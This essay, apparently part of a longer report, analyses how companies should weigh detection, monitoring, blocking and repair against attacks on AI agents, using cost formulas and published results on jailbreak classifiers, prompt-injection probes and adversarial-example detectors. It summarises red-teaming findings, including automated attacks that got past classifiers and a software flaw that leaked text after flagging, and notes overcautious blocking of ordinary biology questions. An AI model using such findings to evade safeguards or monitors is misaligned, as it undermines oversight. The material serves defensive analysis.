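Whether a company should investigate an alert that is probably false depends on what it could lose. Let *q* be the chance that the alert is real, *c* the cost of reviewing it and *L* the loss that a review could still prevent. A review costs *c* and saves *qL* on average, so it is worthwhile when

*q* > *c* / *L*.

If a review costs $5, the company should investigate a possible $100 loss when the chance of an attack is above 5%. For a possible loss of $1 million, the threshold is 0.0005%.

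In the example with a million sessions, reviewing all 10,098 alerts would cost $50,490 and find 99 attacks, or $510 per attack. That is worth paying if finding an attack stops a $3,000 theft, but not if it saves only $100.

If each attack cost $1 million, even a randomly chosen session would be worth reviewing, because its 0.01% chance of being an attack is 20 times the threshold. The detector is still useful because it shows which sessions the company can skip. Only one of the 989,902 sessions it did not flag is an attack, so each has about a 0.0001% chance of being one, which is below the threshold.

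The attacker's objective therefore determines how sensitive the detector should be. A company can ignore weak signals if it is worried about small thefts, but should investigate them if someone may be trying to wipe its ledger. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every attack, so *L* should be halved if they miss half of them. A company that can review only 200 alerts a day should start with those where *qL* is largest, even if others are more likely to be real. For example, it should review an alert with a 2% chance of a $50,000 loss before one with a 50% chance of a $100 loss, because the expected loss is $1,000 rather than $50.

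Automated checks make *c* much lower. The tests in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* made 1.43 million calls to AI models for about $944, or $0.00066 each. At that price, a company could check all million sessions for $660, and the threshold for a $100 loss would fall from 5% to 0.00066%. However, an automated check may be less accurate than a careful person, so it is best used to choose which sessions a person should review.

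### Detecting altered inputs

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting a doctored picture and working out what the original showed are closely related tasks, even though detection seems easier.

Tramèr shows how to turn a detector that can reject suspicious images into a classifier that labels every image. If the detector labels the original image correctly, and either labels it correctly or rejects it after an attacker makes any change up to a distance *ε*, then the classifier gives the right label for every change up to *ε*/2.

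The classifier first runs the detector on the altered image. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within *ε*/2 of it for one the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that image. The search always succeeds, because the original image is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from the original, so the detector's label for it must be correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

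The search would take far too long to be practical, but the proof is a useful check on researchers' claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than any then known. For one detector, researchers claimed 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images against changes of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45. The best classifier at the time reached 30% against changes of that size. Most of the researchers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, not on attacks adapted to the detector. Others later broke many of these detectors.

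The proof does not rule out good detectors. A very slow but robust classifier might be easier to build than a fast one, although Tramèr knows of no way to use this. Detection can also handle larger changes than classification can. Among defences with mathematical guarantees, one classifier kept 39% accuracy against changes of a given size, and a detector kept 37% against changes twice that size.

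The result also covers only changes whose size can be measured as a distance, and Tramèr could not extend it to attacks that cover part of an image with a patch. The result does not limit detectors that use other information, such as who sent an invoice or where the money is going.

#### A detector tested against an attacker who knows about it

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that uses the internal signals of an image classifier. A classifier processes an image in layers, and the effect of an attacker's small change often grows sharply at a few of them. The detector checks whether the signals in earlier layers match those in the last one. It also alters the image slightly and checks whether the prediction becomes unusually unstable. It needs only harmless images for setup. It adds about 1.5 times the classifier's size, compared with nearly 12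 times for BEYOND, a rival detector.

On a standard group of attacks against CIFAR-10 images, the detector gave an attacked image a higher score than a harmless one 99.99% of the time. Yun and colleagues then tested it against attackers who knew how it worked and tried to fool both it and the classifier. The table shows how often the attacker failed, among images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly:

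| Attack | 5% false alarms | 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack with small changes | 75.4% | 99.6% |
| The same attack with changes about three times as large | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| Attack aimed directly at the detector's score, with the larger changes | 20.7–23.4% | 68.5–74.8% |
| Attack aimed directly at the score of a system with an adversarially trained classifier | 93.3–93.6% | 96.3–97.3% |

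With a false alarm rate of 5%, the attack aimed at the detector's score succeeded on more than three-quarters of the images. Raising that rate to 50%, which meant rejecting half of all harmless images, reduced the attack's success to between a quarter and a third. The company with a million sessions would then get almost 500,000 false alarms.

The combination with an adversarially trained classifier did much better. Most of the protection probably came from the classifier, since raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 50% added only three or four points. The 93% is not directly comparable with the figure of about 79% that the best classifiers in Tramèr's comparison achieved against changes half as large. Yun and colleagues leave out images that the classifier mislabelled before the attack and do not count false alarms as errors, whereas Tramèr counts both as errors.

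The attacker's knowledge made a large difference. When an attacker could see only the classifier's output and had 1,000 tries per image, the attack failed on 5.5% of images without the detector and 97.6% with it. Yun and colleagues say that stronger attacks remain to be tested. They also found that a threshold chosen for one set of images can flag far too many harmless images when image quality or another property changes. Resetting the threshold with new harmless examples brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%.

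Prompt-injection detectors have a similar problem. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that detectors often flagged harmless conversations that resembled attacked ones. Adding such conversations to the training data cut false alarms on them from 57% to 22%. But in applications not covered by the training data, the improved detector stopped a median of 74% of successful attacks, compared with 87% for the standard one, at a similar cost. A company should measure both the false-alarm rate and the share of attacks stopped on its own traffic before relying on a published score.

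### Screening conversations for jailbreaks

The most detailed public evidence on detectors in a large AI service comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifier models that check what users ask and what the main model writes. A language model generates training examples for them from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The researchers then translate the examples, reword them and combine them with known jailbreaks. The output classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop an answer partway through.

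Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions about a subject. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it unusable.

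In automated tests, a later version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded system, though that figure rests on about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The human attackers had tested the prototype but not this version, so the best evidence of robustness and the best evidence of few extra refusals and low running cost came from different systems.

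Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) largely closed this gap in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The older design checked questions and answers separately, so it could miss a harmful answer written in code words that the question had set up. Checking the whole exchange made such tricks harder but took 50% more compute, so they added a lightweight first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on signals that the main model has already produced, so it needs almost no extra compute.

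| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers checked separately | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Whole exchange checked | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check first | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to check every exchange with the larger classifier. If the older design still adds 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the new one adds less than 1%. Its probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second check in a month-long trial. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar design at Google, where a probe checks first and a language model examines the cases that need a closer look.

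The refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, some of which may have been justified. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the earlier 0.38%, but they measured the older design at 0.073% themselves, so the new design improves on it much less than that comparison suggests.

Differences in robustness are also uncertain because serious jailbreaks were rare. Attackers found 13 in the older design and two, five and one in the other three systems, but the number of attempts differed. They spent 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found only one serious jailbreak and no universal one.

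Results from paid attackers working mostly by hand are a poor guide to what a well-funded opponent could do. Zhu and colleagues later tested an automated attack on three Claude models protected by these classifiers. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past the latest classifier 92–100% of the time and reduced the models' performance by less than 5%. Such an automated search probably makes many failed attempts. A detector that tracks accounts over time might flag them even if one that checks single exchanges does not.

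### The cost of blocking to be safe

An automatic block requires no reviewer, but a mistaken one costs a legitimate user something. If that cost is *h*, blocking is worthwhile when

*q* > *h* / (*h* + *L*).

If a mistaken block costs a user $2 and a successful attack would do $1 billion of damage, the system should block any request with more than a one in 500 million chance of being an attack. That could include a very large share of ordinary questions.

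Anthropic made this kind of decision when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". A blocked request goes to a weaker model, so the user usually still gets an answer, which lowers *h*. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

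An average can hide how badly the safeguards affect some users. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found refusal rates well above 5% on ordinary medical questions, including standard exam material and routine descriptions of inherited diseases. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic's biology classifier was responsible. It likely was, because Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company intentionally blocked almost all biology questions at launch, accepting false alarms because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which reduced the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. It said the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but did not publish a detection rate.

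The rule also depends on how much of the loss a block would prevent. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, *L* is close to zero. In June, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. By Anthropic's account of the risk, the classifier's direct benefit was small, though the government's concerns gave the company another reason to act.

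On Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, a jailbreak gets the lowest rating if it gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, however easy it is to use. Otherwise, the rating depends on how much the jailbreak helps, how many tasks it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easily attackers can find it.

### How long there is to respond

*L* falls as time passes, at a rate that depends on the attacker's objective. For the invoice agent, the deadlines might be:

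| Attacker's objective | When a response has to come | What remains possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Steal money | Before the thief withdraws it | A claim against the bank or insurer |
| Copy suppliers' prices | Before the data leaves the company | Warning suppliers and changing future bids |
| Delete the ledger | Before the agent carries out the command | Restoring a backup and repeating recent work |
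| Corrupt the ledger unnoticed | Before the errors reach most of the backups | Checking every record the agent could have changed |

Suppose a reviewer needs four hours to reach an alert. The reviewer can still save all of a suspicious $20,000 transfer if the bank holds it until the next morning, but the review comes too late if the agent has already emailed the price list to a competitor. The company should therefore check such emails before the agent sends them, even if that delays some legitimate messages. For hidden damage that builds up over months, comparing the ledger with bank statements every week may be more useful than an instant alert.

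A correct alert can be useless if the response comes too late. In Anthropic's first contest, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a mistake in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words, before the answer stopped. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this mistake.

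Payments leave more time to respond. In a case from May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent wire transfer of $1.5 million. The attacker had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. An email from the customer's real address and a call that seemed to confirm it might not have looked suspicious, but the bank could still refuse to send the money.

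Anthropic, which makes the model, is the only source for this story. It did not name the bank or say what the model noticed, how many false alarms it raised or whether the bank's usual checks would have caught the fraud. The case is weak evidence of how well the model detects fraud, but a good example of when a review is worthwhile. A 0.033% chance that the transfer was fraudulent would justify an investigation even if it cost $500, including a call to the customer on a number the bank already had.

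### When the attacker wants false alarms

A saboteur can disrupt a company by setting off false alarms, even when the detector works as designed. Suppose the former employee sends 2,000 harmless invoices containing phrases that look like hidden instructions. If the detector flags them all and the company reviews 200 alerts a day at $5 each, the reviews take ten days and cost $10,000, while real suppliers wait for their money. Blocking suspicious invoices automatically would save the reviewers' time, but a saboteur who can make real suppliers' invoices look suspicious could then get those invoices blocked.

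A thief may also cause false alarms so that staff learn to ignore them, as in the nuisance attacks that Rosenthal and colleagues described. Axelsson cites related advice from 1948 that a burglar should try to get round an alarm during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

The company can limit the damage by treating all alerts from one sender as a single case. This helps less if the attacker uses many addresses, but an automated second check of all 2,000 invoices would cost about $1.32 at the price in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*. The company can also decide in advance that, when the queue is full, it will keep paying established suppliers their usual amounts and hold only payments to new accounts or for unusual sums. The saboteur would then delay few real payments, and the thief would still have to wait for a reviewer.

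## Dividing effort between fixing and detecting

Few companies can afford to repair every flaw and watch every transaction, so they have to decide how much of each to do.

### An illustrative case: the refund agent

Suppose a shop has an AI agent that can issue refunds and edit customer records. Someone discovers that wording a complaint a certain way occasionally makes the agent do whatever the message asks. In this invented case, finding the flaw costs $3,000, each attempt costs $0.50 and succeeds 2% of the time, and each success earns a thief $120.

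By the earlier formula for the attacker's gain, leaving out punishment and the cost of cashing in, the thief makes an average of

0.02 × $120 − $0.50 = $1.90

per attempt, and recovers the $3,000 after about 1,580 attempts. If the shop detects the campaign and ends it at 1,000, the thief loses $1,100 on average.

The shop loses money too, about $2,400 on roughly 20 false refunds. Monitoring deters only thieves who expect it. A thief who has already spent the $3,000 can't get it back by stopping, and each further attempt still brings in $1.90 on average.

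A saboteur could use the same flaw to make the agent erase the customer records, and would need to succeed only once. The earlier formula for repeated attempts gives an 87% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and almost 100% after 1,000. To keep the risk under 5%, the shop would have to stop the saboteur after two attempts, since a third would raise it to 5.9%.

Suppose a repair cuts the success rate to 0.01%. Each attempt then costs the thief 50 cents and brings in about one cent on average, so the theft ends. The thief would lose money on average at any success rate below about 0.42%. No such threshold applies to the saboteur, who still has a 9.5% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts and about a 1% chance within 100.

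Detection is rarely certain after a fixed number of attempts, so it may be more realistic to give each attempt a chance *d* of exposing the attacker. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the saboteur succeeds before the shop can step in with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

Before the repair, a detector must expose the saboteur on at least 39% of attempts to keep this below 5%. After the repair, 0.19% is enough, so the shop could set the detector's threshold high and get few false alarms. Even without the repair, a detector that notices only 0.063% of the thief's attempts would, on average, end the campaign at about the break-even point.

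### When attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, which is often untrue of real attempts. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test in which prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15. If the attempts had been independent with equal odds, the figure for 15 attempts would have been about 38%.

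A likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others, as in the earlier comparison of systems X and Y. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in repeated attempts at maths problems and jailbreaks, where a few very resistant prompts accounted for most of the remaining failures.

The refund agent's 2% success rate could also be an average over products that differ in a similar way. Perhaps the trick works 20% of the time for a tenth of the shop's products and never for the rest. A saboteur who picks one product at random and keeps asking about it would then have at most a 10% chance of ever succeeding. But a thief who works out which products are vulnerable would make $23.50 per attempt on average and recover the $3,000 after about 128 attempts, well before the monitoring ends the campaign at 1,000.

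Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports both of the figures a company would need: the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one does. In tests of coding agents, two versions of an automated attacker made 200 attempts at prompt injection in each of 40 scenarios. The results for Claude Opus 5, with and without probes that inspect what the agent reads, were:

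| Attacker | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | No | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Earlier version | Yes | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger version | No | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger version | Yes | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

If each of the earlier attacker's attempts had independently had a 2.68% chance of success, it would have succeeded in nearly all 40 scenarios instead of 27. Part of the variation may come from the setup, because a safety filter sent more than half of the requests to an older model.

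How much the probes help against the stronger attacker depends on its objective. They cut its successful attempts by 80%, so a thief would lose most of the takings. But a saboteur who needs only one success in 200 tries would have succeeded in every scenario, with or without the probes. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the developers trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios and nobody stopped it after repeated failures.

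Attempts against different companies can also succeed or fail together. If a thousand people's agents summarise their inboxes, the same malicious email may work on all of them or on none. For the developer of such an agent, the worst outcome is therefore far worse than the average one.

Attackers can also learn from their failures. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models attackers who have to get through several defences and can always get past a defence again once they have beaten it. In its example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each defence takes an average of 20 attempts to beat, and each attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker. Lohn calculates that the chance of anyone getting through all 15 undetected is less than 5%.

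This figure is much too low because Lohn assumes every attacker needs the average number of attempts. But in his model the number varies, and the attackers who get through are those who happen to need far fewer. The formula used for the saboteur gives an attacker a 51% chance of beating one defence before being exposed, and so about a 1 in 22,000 chance of beating all 15. With 100,000 attackers, a breach is about 99% likely.

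His broader conclusion holds up better. Doubling the number of defences to 30 would reduce the chance of a breach to about 0.02%, and keeping 15 but doubling the detection rate would reduce it to about 1%. Modest improvements can therefore offset a very large increase in the number of attackers, provided that the defences fail independently. Three filters built on the same language model may not, because the same sentence could get past all of them.

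### Where to put the monitoring

A company that cannot watch everything has to choose what to watch, and attackers may adapt to its choice. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender first commits to a plan for dividing its resources, usually by assigning them at random with fixed probabilities. The attacker observes these probabilities and then picks the best target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* describes two systems built on this idea, one that schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and one that assigns air marshals to flights.

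Suppose the shop has one reviewer, who can watch either refunds (target A) or customer records (target B) at any moment. An attack on the target under watch fails and costs nobody anything. Otherwise, in thousands of dollars:

| Target | Thief gains | Shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| A: refunds | 10 | 2 |
| B: customer records | 4 | 20 |

The shop loses only 2 from refund fraud because its payment company covers the other 8. If the reviewer watches A for a share *c* of the time, chosen at random, the thief expects 10(1 − *c*) from attacking A and 4*c* from attacking B. These are equal when *c* is 10/14, or about 71%. Until *c* reaches that level, the thief prefers A, and watching A more reduces the shop's loss. If *c* goes any higher, the thief switches to B, which costs the shop far more, so the best split against a thief is about 71% on A.

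A saboteur who values the shop's loss compares 2(1 − *c*) with 20*c*. These are equal when *c* is 1/11, so the best split is 91% on B. The shop's average loss per attack is:

| Split | Thief attacks | Saboteur attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 71% on A, for a thief | 0.6 | 14.3 |
| 91% on B, for a saboteur | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Preparing for a saboteur when a thief comes adds 1.2 to the shop's loss, while the opposite mistake adds 12.5. If *s* is the chance that the attacker is a saboteur, the split for a thief gives an average loss of 0.57 + 13.71*s*. Once *s* is above 1 in 11, this exceeds the 1.82 lost under the split for a saboteur, so the shop should switch to that split. No intermediate split does better than both, because the average loss changes linearly between them.

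*EI-MTD (2020)* applies this kind of game, with several types of attacker and a known probability for each, to attacks on AI models. In practice those probabilities are guesses, but a shop needs a much less precise guess to decide whether the probability of a saboteur is above or below 1 in 11 than to estimate the probability itself.

The 71% split is also fragile. It leaves the thief indifferent between the two targets, and the usual solution assumes that he then attacks the one the defender prefers. At 72% he would choose the records. If the shop had misjudged the records' value to him, and it was 6 instead of 4, he would switch at 62.5%, and a shop that watched refunds 71% of the time would lose 14.3. Watching refunds 60% of the time would protect against that error and raise the shop's loss only from 0.6 to 0.8.

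*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) explains that random monitoring helps only if the attacker knows how monitoring time is divided but not what is being monitored now. If refunds take noticeably longer whenever the reviewer is watching them, a thief can tell when the records are unguarded. The shop would then do best to watch the records all the time and accept a loss of 2 on refunds.

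It should do the same if one attacker can hit both targets at once. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, several of the standard results fail in that case. How much attackers observe is also in doubt. The usual argument for letting the defender commit first, as *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) describes it, is that a defender can build a reputation for a particular split, but an attacker who tries one target only briefly may never learn of that reputation.

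If the shop fixed either target completely, the reviewer could watch the other one all the time, and in this model the loss would be zero against both attackers. The shop could then choose the cheaper repair. But real reviewers miss some attacks, and a missed attack on the records does ten times as much damage as one on the other target, which is a reason to repair the records.

### How much to spend in total

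The best-known model of how much a company should spend on security comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let *L* be the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one, and *v* the chance that an attempt succeeds without further spending. If the company spends *z*, the chance of success falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the net benefit is

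(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*))*L* − *z*.

The company should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. For two broad families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*.

For example, suppose a company expects to lose $100,000, and spending *z* reduces this to $100,000 / (1 + *z*/$25,000). The first $25,000 saves $50,000, but another $25,000 would save only about $16,700. The best amount to spend is $25,000, or 25% of the expected loss. The 37% is an upper limit, and Gordon and Loeb expect the best amount to be well below it in most cases.

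In one of the two families, the best amount to spend is zero when *v* is very low and also when it is very high. A system that nearly every attack defeats may be too expensive to protect, so the company gets more from spending on moderately vulnerable ones. It can still avoid leaving the worst system exposed by withdrawing that system's permissions or switching it off.

The model makes strong assumptions. The company is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. It faces a single threat, decides once, and cannot make attacks less likely. Each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. The loss falls only on the company and is not catastrophic.

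#### Why a repair can break the 37% rule

The limit also depends on the shape of *S*. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructs a case in which spending *b* removes the vulnerability completely:

*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)ᵏ, for *z* below *b*.

When *k* is just above 2, the best amount to spend can be close to 50% of the expected loss. A small adjustment to the function makes it satisfy all the original conditions. If the curve can be slightly less smooth, *k* can approach 1 and the best amount can approach 100%. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model, accepts that the 37% rule does not always hold.

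Mathematicians have since proved that the rule does hold if each further dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the one before. This condition is plausible for monitoring, where a second reviewer mostly catches attacks that the first would have caught anyway. It fits many repairs poorly, because the last few hours of work close the hole. If a $60,000 repair would eliminate an expected loss of $100,000 and half a repair would achieve nothing, the company should pay for the full repair, although it costs 60% of the expected loss.

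#### Attackers who respond to the spending

A repair can also make attacks less likely, a possibility excluded from the model. Cutting the refund trick's success rate from 2% to 0.4% removes 80% of the risk if the number of attempts stays the same. But at the lower rate a thief would lose two cents per attempt on average and would have no reason to try, so the repair removes all of the expected theft.

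*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker to the model and finds that the defender may do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss. The original model recommends too little spending at many levels of vulnerability. The best amount can also jump from nothing to a large sum after a small change in vulnerability, because a defence that fails to deter the attacker may be mostly wasted. These findings assume an attacker who weighs costs against gains, so they apply better to a thief than to a former employee with a grudge.

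In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) model attacks that temporarily raise the chance of further attacks, as might happen after someone publishes a flaw. With the values they use for one simulation, each attack triggers an average of 0.6 more. They find that a company does better by adjusting its spending as attacks arrive than by following a fixed plan. Monitoring is the easiest part of the budget to raise at short notice, because repairs take time to build and test.

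Cutting that budget in quiet periods is riskier, because the attacker may only be waiting, like the patient adversary in Hirota's model.

### When other people bear the loss

The shop in the Stackelberg example has little reason to protect refunds because its payment company covers 80% of the loss. If the shop bore the full loss of 10, it would move most of its monitoring to the records only if it thought the chance of a saboteur was above 1 in 3, instead of 1 in 11. Between those two probabilities, the shop's best choice for itself leaves the payment company exposed to refund losses.

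The same problem affects how much a company spends in total. Suppose the company with an expected loss of $100,000 would also expose its customers to an expected loss of $300,000. It would still spend $25,000, which leaves combined losses of $200,000. Spending $75,000 would halve these to $100,000. The extra $50,000 would save the company $25,000 and its customers $75,000, so it is worthwhile for them combined, but the company has no financial reason to spend it.

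Gordon and others extended their model to such cases in 2015. According to the summary in *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), counting other people's losses raises the best amount to spend by at most 37% of those losses. In the example, that limit is about $110,000, and the actual increase is $50,000. The limit presumably fails in the same circumstances as the original one.

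A contract or law that makes the company compensate its customers would give it a reason to spend the extra money. This requirement would help less if the company could go bankrupt before paying, or if customers could not show which breach had harmed them.

With AI agents, the developer of the underlying model is often in the best position to repair it. One improvement to the model can protect every business that uses it, while a detector installed by one business protects only that business. A thousand businesses that each expect to lose $500 might all decide that a $20,000 repair isn't worth it, although together they expect to lose $500,000. The developer has a reason to pay for the repair only if it expects to lose business, or owes its customers compensation, when their agents fail.

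### Choosing a response

Whether a repair is expensive depends on what the company would lose without it. Suppose the shop can repair the refund agent for $8,000 or monitor it for $2,000 a year, which ends each campaign at 1,000 attempts. Two thieves a year try the trick without knowing about the monitoring. There may also be a 5% chance of a saboteur, who would do $200,000 of damage and would make up to 10,000 attempts if nobody stepped in. The expected cost in the first year, including losses, is:

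| Measure | Thieves only | Thieves and a possible saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $6,800 | $16,800 |
| Repair | $8,000 | $14,300 |
| Both | $10,000 | $10,950 |

If the only attackers are thieves, monitoring is the cheapest defence in the first year. Over two years it costs $13,600, while the repair still costs $8,000 if it lasts. But repairs sometimes fail, and a new version of the model may bring the flaw back. Even a small chance of a saboteur makes it worth paying for both, because the repair lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds and monitoring limits the number of attempts.

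The table below is a suggested starting point for other cases. A repair counts as cheap if it costs less than the losses monitoring would fail to prevent while the system is in use.

| Attacker's objective | Can the company undo the loss? | If the repair is cheap | If the repair is expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, for a while | Repair the flaw, and keep holding unusual payments | Hold payments and lower the limits until the attack no longer pays |
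| Money | No | Repair the flaw before the agent makes more payments | Cap what the agent can pay, and review large payments first |
| Damage | Yes, from backups | Repair the flaw, and test the backups | Monitor closely, and make backups more often |
| Damage | No | Switch the function off until the repair is ready | Withdraw the permission, or have a person approve each action |
| Information | No | Repair the flaw, and look for earlier leaks | Remove the data from the agent's reach, and check outgoing messages |
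| Attention | Rarely | Repair the flaw, and credit whoever reported it | Limit what a demonstration could do, and explain the remaining risk |

If the company can't tell what the attacker wants, it should use the row for damage, unless it has good reason to think a saboteur very unlikely. The review threshold from the previous section then determines which alerts a person should review.

One agent may need several rows. The shop's agent has to issue refunds, so the shop might keep that permission and hold unusual refunds for a day. But it probably never needs to erase a customer's record. Withdrawing that permission could take an engineer an hour, and the saboteur would then have no chance of erasing the records through the agent, however many attempts he made.
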